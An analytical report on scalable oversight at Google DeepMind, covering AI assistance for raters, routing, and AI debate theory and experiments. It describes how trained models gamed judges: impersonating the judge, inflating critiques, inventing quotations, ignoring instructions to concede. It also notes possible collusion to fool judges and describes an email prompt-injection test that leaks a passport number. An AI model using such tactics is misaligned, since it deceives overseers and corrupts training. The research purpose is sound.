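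In the first wave of the real experiment, 475 people rated all the sentences without help, giving about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. Individually, they were right 75.1 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues put the accuracy of the majority vote at 80.6 per cent in one passage of the paper and 84.7 per cent in another, both below the AI rater's 87.7 per cent.

The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the set. The AI was right on only 60.5 per cent of these, while the majority of raters was right on 71.3 per cent (p = 0.006). Sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent (p = 0.012). This matches the gain of about 1.6 points expected from multiplying the share of sentences sent to people by the raters' advantage on them (0.146 × 10.8).

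These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, roughly 111 of them among the 280 sentences sent to people. Routing therefore gave people nearly half of the mistakes in a seventh of the sentences. The AI made the other 125 or so with higher confidence, and they went straight into the final ratings, where they account for about three fifths of the errors that remained after routing.

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on this exact value, but the gain could still be smaller on new sentences.

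### What raters saw

People did better than the AI on those 280 sentences, so it was unclear whether the AI's help would be any use to them there. The team ran ten experiments at the same time, with about 72 people in each and nobody in more than one. Raters in one experiment worked without help. The others saw:

- the AI's search queries and results
- the search results plus "evidence", meaning the quotations the AI had selected
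- one of six combinations of the AI's reasoning (with its evidence), its verdict and its confidence
- a "debate", in which one full AI report argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate

Only search results with evidence produced a significant improvement. Raters who saw them rated 73.3 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent for unassisted raters (p = 0.023). In the researchers' statistical model, the evidence multiplied the odds of a correct rating by about 1.36, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.04 to 1.78. This support is fairly weak because the team compared nine kinds of help with the same unassisted group. A standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

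The pattern behind the averages is more convincing. The table groups sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45 per cent is a calculation from the rest of its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 per cent. (One caption in the paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3 per cent, but the split between right and wrong verdicts fits 67.3.)

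Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it when it was right, but also too often when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a slight average benefit. Shah and colleagues had warned about this over-reliance. Jain and colleagues considered raters over-reliant when they did significantly worse with assistance than without it on items the AI got wrong. They also found over-reliance when they showed raters the confidence score along with the reasoning and verdict, and when they showed the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning. When they showed only the verdict, the drop was just short of significant. The screen had warned raters that the AI's report might be misleading.

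Evidence probably worked better because raters could use what the AI had found without being told what to conclude. If the AI drew the wrong conclusion from a good quotation, the rater could still draw the right one. Search results alone, without selected quotations, left accuracy almost unchanged at 68.7 per cent.

Debate did not lead to over-reliance, but raters who saw it scored 64.9 per cent, slightly below those without help, and did no better when the AI's majority verdict was right. This was a poor test of debate because the team had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters also had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition, and many may have ignored it.

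The researchers also offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80 per cent of their answers right. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance, and among raters who could earn it, evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy (72.4 against 68.9 per cent, p = 0.35). Every kind of help also made raters slower, so a developer's fixed budget buys fewer ratings.

### The effect of practice

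The team repeated the evidence experiment with enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so that it could combine evidence with routing. The majority was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. Accuracy across the whole set reached 91.3 per cent, two percentage points higher than with routing to unassisted raters.

Practice may explain much of those two points. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, whereas anyone from the earlier experiments could join the repeat. In a third wave with the same pool of people, unassisted raters were individually right on 82.7 per cent of all sentences, up from 75.1. Routing sentences to them gave 90.3 per cent accuracy, and routing to raters who saw evidence gave 90.5. The evidence made no significant difference on the sentences people rated. Showing the full report with its verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences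 from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004).

Routing therefore has firmer support than assistance. It beat the AI alone with both new and practised raters, although both tests used the same sentences and the same AI. Showing raters evidence clearly helped only the less practised group, and professional raters get far more practice than these participants did. Without routing, no form of help made raters as accurate as the AI alone. Jain and colleagues note the same limit in McAleese and colleagues' experiment on code, where raters working with the critic did not outperform the critic alone.

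### Longer and more specialised work

A quotation from a web page can settle whether nitrogen feeds algae, but not whether a clause deep in a new contract conflicts with another. A rater without legal training might not recognise the conflict even when shown both clauses. The DeepMind experiment did not test this kind of work.

Rishub Jain, joint first author of the fact-checking paper, led two studies in 2026 that covered a wider range of tasks. The earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people from Prolific. On questions about long texts, the model was right 80.6 per cent of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 61.1 per cent of the time. On specialist science questions, the scores were 68.2 and 44.3 per cent.

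Routing raised overall accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of items, so a perfect router would have reached 77.8 per cent. The model's confidence was a poor predictor of which items those were. On tests of spotting deception, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

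Xu and colleagues also had the model break difficult items into smaller questions and give people the ones it was unsure about. When an item was a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model broke the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions but never asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The raters had no specialist training, so the study cannot show how much a physicist would help with a physics question.

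In a later and larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. People were 62.5 per cent accurate and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent, but they were often right on different items. Always choosing whichever was right would have given 78.0 per cent. The researchers tried routing items between people and AI with 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and rater. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two alone.

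Overall accuracy again masked declines in some cases. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument, their overall accuracy barely changed, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the changes.

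Neither 2026 study tested evidence without a verdict, the one kind of help that had worked in the DeepMind experiment. But they cast doubt on whether routing by confidence works well outside fact-checking, where the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy. Shi and colleagues also found that human errors overlapped less with a model's errors than Sonnet's did with Gemini's, so a second AI judge may add less than a person of similar accuracy.

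Many ratings have no correct label to be compared with. Jain and colleagues argue that people are right by definition about human preferences and so will always have something to contribute. A reader of the post by Bridgers and colleagues objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts and sometimes disown their answers after more thought.

### Any use in Gemini's training

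Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of assisted and routed ratings but did not train a chatbot on them. They suggest that their findings could directly improve evaluations of how factual language models are, and they do not report that Google used such ratings to train Gemini. Training would be a harder test, because a model rewarded by raters who see evidence might learn to make claims that are easy to support with a quotation, whether or not they are true.

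The paper includes two small details about practice at Google. Some raters had gained experience on "other teams' factuality tasks", so the Rater Assist team was not the only one using this pool of people to check facts. Jain and colleagues also remark that if AI raters supplied all the training feedback in future, people would still train and evaluate those AI raters, "as is the case today". They do not say whether the people who do this now have any AI help.

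## Debate, from weak judges in 2024 to training in 2026

Debate did not help the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, but the model that wrote both sides had not been trained to debate. Google DeepMind has tested debate more directly in two other studies, both with a language model as the judge instead of a human. The 2024 study also used untrained debaters, while the 2026 study trained a Gemini model through debate.

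### One path through a tree of arguments

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

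Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's reply would have missed this solution, and possibly the passport problem too. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

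A full comparison of the two destinations would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else, with objections to each point and replies to each objection. These arguments form a tree far too large for the judge to read. The judge follows one path through it, which is informative because strong opponents chose it. If Alice had a better reply to the passport point, she would have used it. A debater who switches to a third destination halfway through loses, because they have conceded that their first answer was not the best. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a novice can't evaluate a professional's move but can watch the rest of the game and count the score.

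The proposal depends on lies being easier to refute than to sustain, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Lies may be easier to refute because a false answer usually needs other false statements to support it, and the opponent has to expose only one.

### What debate could achieve in theory

To work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a fast computer program. A program that checks answers without help can handle the class NP, which Shah and colleagues later used as an analogy for human ratings. With an opponent, it can handle more. In a two-step debate, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob gives:

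there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's decision, where 1 means that Alice wins. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets debate solve harder problems. If longer questions can have longer debates, within reasonable limits, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

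A simple judge can settle a question that it could never work out alone. For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She gives the correct figure of four for 0 to 7, so she must claim three for 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half.
2. She claims one prime from 8 to 11, which is correct, and two from 12 to 15, which is false. Bob points to 12 to 15.
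3. She claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob points to the second pair.
4. She has to say which of the two is prime and picks 15. The judge checks and finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

The judge has only added small numbers and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the first 2^100 numbers would take about 100 rounds, even though no computer could test them all. If Alice had started with the true count, Bob would have had no half with a false count to point to.

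The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

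### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem revealed by tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only say that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge hears much the same exchange in both cases. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

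They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A mathematical test can show that the number has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, but they could build arguments with the same weakness, and no obvious warning signs, for every physics question they had been studying.

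Checking steps at random usually misses a rare error. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks ten, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. Debate might still settle questions too hard for an unaided person, but far fewer than the PSPACE result suggests.

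Later theoretical work tries to close this gap. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks a problem into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then challenges the estimate it thinks is furthest from the truth. The estimator doesn't have to find the hidden flaw, because a prover that can't find it either has no reliable way to pick out a bad estimate and exploit it.

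Google DeepMind's two experiments used simpler forms of debate, so they don't test this solution.

### The 2024 study of weak judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps a judge that is weaker than the debaters. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine sets, and each question had one correct and one incorrect answer.

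In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, so they could help the judge just by quoting from it. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth set combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the model the wrong answer half the time. In direct answering, the judge chooses an answer without help.

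Debate beat consultancy in all the tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right only 50 per cent of the time. Direct answering is harder to beat, but when the debaters had an article to quote from, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than by answering directly. All the judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. The table shows the results for the five sets in which the judge had the same information as the debaters.

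| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

For questions with images, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. They conclude that debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all. Even GPT-3.5's gain is weak evidence, because it would not be significant after a correction for testing four judges.

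The judge was often the weak point. The team read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge's faulty logic caused the error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

Results were more encouraging in a version closer to real training, in which a model argued for the answer it believed was right. In the conference version of the paper, Kenton and colleagues report that the model chose correctly on 84 per cent of the questions where the judge had the same information as the model. When the model argued alone, judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, they rejected many more of its wrong answers but also accepted somewhat fewer of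 its right ones.

An example with invented acceptance rates shows why this matters for training. A model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. With an opponent, it accepts 88 per cent of the right answers and 55 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy is about 81 per cent in both cases, but the opponent reduces the number of wrong answers it rewards from about 14 to about nine.

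The 2024 study did not train its debaters on the results of their debates, but the theory applies only to debaters that have finished such training. Other researchers had already begun to train debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that training improved the judge's accuracy on a reading task in which half the debaters had to defend a wrong answer.

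### Training with an opponent

Google DeepMind's own training experiment followed in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The tasks were mathematics problems from Google's own collection, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers used half the problems for training and half for testing. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

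The same model plays two roles. It writes a solution as Alice, then reads that solution and writes a short critique as Bob. Both can reason privately before they write, but the judge sees only the solution and the critique. The judge gives eight verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct, and Alice's reward is the share in her favour. If six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

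For comparison, the team trained Alice alone against the same judge, and also trained the model with a verifiable reward based on the true answers. In the debate training, the researchers used those answers only to measure the results.

An invented example shows what Bob adds. Suppose a wrong but persuasive solution wins six of the eight votes and a correct one wins seven. The correct solution earns only 0.125 more, so Alice has little reason to prefer it. If Bob's critiques reduce the wrong solution to two votes and the correct one to six, the difference grows to 0.5. The reward now favours correct work much more strongly, even though the correct solution lost a vote.

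After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Bob may even lie, as long as his attacks make Alice's first answer more reliable. This aim is narrower than in 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would learn to tell the truth.

### Reward and accuracy

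Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60 per cent mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

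To track how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that is guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Suppose that Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and that early in training the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. Later the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Alice still gets 70 problems right, but her average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.92 and the MCC has dropped to 0.29. These numbers are invented, but the judge's MCC did fall steadily when Alice trained alone, and it stayed stable for much longer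 with Bob.

Peak accuracy on the test problems was 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 with debate and 77.3 with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a modest gain. The researchers give a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy with debate levelled off and stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

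The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could itself delay reward hacking, so some of the stability may not be due to Bob's arguments. However, debates with an untrained critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than training Alice alone, which suggests that a critic that learns alongside Alice is essential.

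Two more remedies failed. When the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, as raters do in RLHF, reward hacking began sooner. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

The team also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training Alice alone went wrong faster, and Bob's critique helped less than with the normal judge. Letting Alice reply to Bob recovered much of the loss and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a single critique. In 2024, extra rounds had made no difference. They may help mainly when the judge can't solve the problem itself and the debaters have learned to use them.

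In another test, Alice's prompt included an instruction to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training overrode the instruction and raised her accuracy to a similar peak, with and without Bob. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test because a harmful goal learned in earlier training could be much harder to remove.

### How Bob manipulated the judge

Early runs set no limit on the length of Bob's critiques. He wrote more and more and won almost every debate. The judge favoured long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding them. Kenton and colleagues think current models will probably manipulate the judge in debate training unless developers restrict the players.

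Even with the limits, Bob did not become an honest critic. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. One of his prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when Alice lost, and the reward influenced him more than the prompt. He found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to insist that her errors were catastrophic. He also invented quotations when the judge was the weakened one.

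The word limit may also keep a critic from convincing the judge of a real error, because a subtle error in a long proof can take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or attacking Alice. He improved only slowly. A separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the harder part seems to be convincing this judge.

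Kenton and colleagues describe similar results from another group, Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training.

The Google DeepMind experiment covered only competition mathematics, and it checked the final answer, not the reasoning. Sound and unsound arguments may be harder to tell apart on questions of taste or value. The judge and the debaters also came from the same model family, whereas a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways. Debate also works only if both sides try to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

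### People as designers and auditors

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that developers will use current AI systems to provide the reward for training the next generation. They call this their "current best-guess model of future AI development". The forecast covers frontier training in general and does not describe how Google trains Gemini.

The researchers favor debate because most valuable work has some quality that no program can check, such as whether code will be easy to maintain. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), far too much for a person to judge during training. The researchers hope debate will keep the model judge accurate enough to avoid rewarding bad habits. For example, a coding system that earns reward by altering its tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

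In this arrangement, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but their role is "not to directly evaluate AI outputs". The April 2025 definition of amplified oversight, by contrast, describes feedback from a person. That definition could still set the standard for the model judge, but someone has to check whether the judge's verdicts meet it. The mathematics experiment used an answer key for this, while the auditors have to do it on tasks without one.

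Auditors have more time for each output than raters do. With 2,000 hours of human work, people could give 72 seconds to each of 100,000 outputs or four hours to each of 500. Four hours may be enough to find a flaw that nobody would notice in 72 seconds. But if one verdict in 1,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 500 has only about a 39 per cent chance of including one. An audit also can't help if the flaw is beyond the auditor's understanding, which is the problem amplified oversight was supposed to solve.

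In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already proposed saving human time by training a model to predict how people would judge debates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a human judge but allows for simulated human input, as long as it rewards correct answers reliably enough. Shah and colleagues suggested using the previous generation of AI as an inexpensive judge, meant to approximate a better source of judgements. The 2026 experiment imitates that setup, but its judge was a publicly available model that the researchers did not train on people's verdicts about debates.

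Debate may also work differently when a language model replaces the human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028), while consultancy did not improve it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance.

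The models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. After the debate, the people's accuracy was still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also used debaters with no training in debate, whereas in Google DeepMind's experiment the benefit emerged during training. Trained debaters might help a human judge more, but training would also give them many rounds to learn what persuades people.

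## Which aims appear in the reports, and what silence shows

Google DeepMind's research has tested routing, debate and giving evidence to raters. The main source on whether any of these methods were used to train Gemini is Google's own accounts of training. The table compares the nine aims drawn from the April 2025 paper with the technical reports on Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 and the model cards from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.8 Flash.

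"Described" means that Google reports carrying out the aim for a Gemini model. "Partly described" means that it reports part of the aim but leaves out another important part. "Not described" means only that these documents contain no account of the aim. The sixth aim has two rows because Google gives more information about its reward model than about the Critic.

| Aim | Mark | Basis for the mark |
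|---|---|---|
| 1. Raters see AI help before judging | Not described | In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google mentions only people when it explains how it collects comparisons |
| 2. Developer compares rater and assistant together with each alone | Not described | No such test in the reports or cards |
| 3. Human and AI ratings both contribute | Partly described | Gemini 2.5 report: the reward combines human preferences and the Critic's grades, but Google gives no formula and no rule for assigning items |
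| 4. Developer corrects for raters' biases | Not described | Gemini 2.5 report: general quality control only |
| 5. Debate feeds into training | Not described | No mention in the reports or cards |
| 6a. A reward model stands in for raters | Described | Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports |
| 6b. A prompted model stands in for a costlier judge | Partly described | Gemini 2.5 report: the Critic applies rubrics, but Google names no better source of judgements behind it |
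| 7. Judges refer doubtful cases | Not described | Gemini 2.5 report and Gemini 3 cards: people review flagged answers, but only in safety tests |
| 8. Developer searches for failures and trains on them | Described | Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 reports |
| 9. Final tests use different techniques from training | Partly described | Gemini 2.5 report and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro card: separate testers and unseen prompts, but unidentified automated judges |

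### Marks that needed a judgement

People and AI both contributed to Gemini 2.5's reward, but not in the way the April 2025 paper describes, so the third aim did not earn a higher mark. That paper's hybridisation works on ratings of individual items. If a rater and an AI model disagree about an answer, the developer can look at it and find out which was right. Gemini 2.5's reinforcement learning combines the Critic's grade with the Data Reward Model's prediction of what raters would prefer, usually for an answer that no rater has seen. A disagreement between the two could come from a mistake by the Critic, a mistake by the raters, or a failure to predict the raters' preferences.

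The reports describe adversarial search most fully. Besides red teaming for safety, Google built automated attacks for indirect prompt injection, a security problem in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. In Google's test, an attacker emails the user such instructions, and the user asks Gemini to summarise recent emails. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker a passport number from the conversation history.

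Google tried three ways of generating the hidden instructions on 500 scenarios set aside for testing. Depending on the method, the attacks succeeded 88 to 99 per cent of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31 to 64 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google attributes the improvement to adversarial training added for the 2.5 models. Because a program can check whether a passport number has leaked, nobody has to judge whether the answer was good. The result is therefore progress on the eighth aim, but it doesn't show how well Google's judges recognise subtler failures.

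The closest match in the documents to the seventh aim is the manual review of answers that an automated judge rates as bad in safety tests. Google's AI responsibility update (2026) reports a similar mix of automated systems and human review for monitoring products after launch. Shah and colleagues want people, or a stronger model, to review answers for which the automated judge's verdict is uncertain, including some that it would otherwise have passed, and to do so during training as well.

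It is harder to judge whether the ninth aim appears in the reports. A group outside the development team tests Gemini models before release with prompts that the developers never see, and specialist red teamers look for weaknesses by hand. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind extended the manual search to problems outside its strict policies. Unseen prompts protect against a model that has learned the test questions, but they protect less against one that has learned to fool a particular kind of judge. Google bases its automated development tests on the same policies as its safety training. If prompted Gemini models grade both, an answer that misleads the Critic may also mislead the test's grader.

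Google DeepMind reports that it refines its automated tests to reduce false positives and false negatives. To do that, it must compare the tests' results with better judgements, perhaps from its own staff, but it doesn't identify those judgements.

### Is the Critic amplified oversight?

The Critic is the most important case to classify because it is the clearest example of an AI system's judgement contributing to Gemini's reward. If it counts as amplified oversight, Google was already using the first part of its alignment plan by June 2025.

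Having a model grade answers against a rubric arguably goes some way towards the second condition in the paper's definition, unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The people who write a rubric can take weeks over it and argue about hard cases, whereas a rater may have only a few minutes for each comparison. The model can then apply the rubric to far more answers than people could grade.

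A rubric also breaks a hard question into easier ones. "Is this good medical advice?" might become three questions about whether the answer addresses the symptoms, agrees with medical consensus and tells the patient when to see a doctor. Shah and colleagues summarise amplified oversight as reducing questions too hard to supervise directly to ones that people can probably supervise. Their paper also lists Constitutional AI, which is closely related to the Critic, as a method of amplified oversight.

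The difficulty is in meeting the definition's first condition, that the person giving feedback understands all the reasons why the AI system produced the output. The Critic only grades, and Google's account does not describe it explaining a flaw to a person who would otherwise have missed it. The rubric's subquestions are fixed before anyone has seen the answer, and no person checks how the Critic answers them. In a debate, by contrast, the opponent can choose a question that exposes the weakness of the particular answer, and the judge decides it.

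A Critic grading with a rubric can sometimes judge an answer better than the rubric's author would, so the common objection that a rubric is only as good as its author's understanding is slightly too strong. Suppose a rubric awards four points for dosage advice that is safe for the patient, and its author knows that some drugs interact but has never heard of one rare interaction. If the Critic can identify that interaction, it can mark down an answer that the author would have passed. But the Critic may also mark down an answer because of an interaction that does not exist, and the author can't tell from the grade alone whether the interaction is real.

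Shah and colleagues require good reasons to believe that a method correctly extends human judgement to cases that people cannot understand directly. A rubric does not provide those reasons for the part of the judgement that the Critic supplies. They anticipate this problem with Constitutional AI, where people may find it hard to verify that a constitution is correctly specified and applied, and it is one of their reasons for moving on from critique to debate.

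Testing the judge could supply some of the missing assurance. Shah and colleagues suggest altering real outputs slightly so that they contain a known failure, then checking whether the judge detects it. Their concern is a judge that deliberately lets bad behaviour through, and they think catching such a judge half the time would probably be enough to train the behaviour away. The same test could reveal unintentional mistakes by the Critic. But it covers only failures that someone knows how to construct, and Google has published no such results for the Critic.

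Google DeepMind's own debate experiment is further evidence against counting the Critic as amplified oversight, because it used a lone model judge as the baseline that debate was supposed to improve on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless the training process prevents this. Unlike their judge, the Critic has rubrics, and the reward also comes from a model of human preferences. Those differences may make the Critic more robust, but they do not help a human overseer notice more.

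By this definition, the Critic, as Google describes it, fairly clearly belongs under what the paper calls guiding model behaviour rather than amplified oversight. In that category, inexpensive judges apply an existing standard to many outputs. The Critic's documented advantages are scale and easy revision, and Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that amplified oversight does not necessarily include scaling to many situations.

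For ordinary work, a Critic that cheaply applies the same standard as a human rater may be enough, because a rater can usually recognise hate speech or a needless refusal without help. The classification would change if Google had tuned the Critic to match judgements people reached with AI assistance, but Google does not describe any such step.

### What the dates allow

Gemini 2.5 Pro was public by 2 April 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so its first version was trained before the agenda could have influenced it as a published plan.

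The June report also covers later versions of the model. Google ran its dangerous-capability tests on versions up to 17 June, which left ten or eleven weeks for more post-training after the paper came out. That might be enough time to revise a rubric, but it is very little time to design, test and introduce a new way for raters to work. The report doesn't mention rater assistance or debate, but this is almost no evidence about whether Google later adopted the agenda.

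However, the methods are older than the paper. In August 2024, the AGI safety team described amplified oversight as one of its main bets of the previous year and a half, and Bridgers described a working fact-checking assistant in July 2024. Google could have used an early form of rater assistance for Gemini 2.5 without a published agenda, so the report is still relevant to whether the research had reached Gemini by then.

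Gemini 3 Pro, a new model released seven months after the paper, is a better test of adoption. Its knowledge cutoff of January 2025 suggests that much of its pre-training data predates the agenda, but much of its post-training probably took place after April. Google DeepMind had even more time to apply the agenda to the models released in 2026. However, the documents for these later models give the least detail about the reward.

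### How much silence proves

The absence of a method from a document counts against its use only to the extent that the document would have mentioned it. Let m be the probability that Google would have mentioned a method if it had used it, and assume that Google would not claim a method it had not used. Then

odds that Google used it, given silence = odds beforehand × (1 − m)

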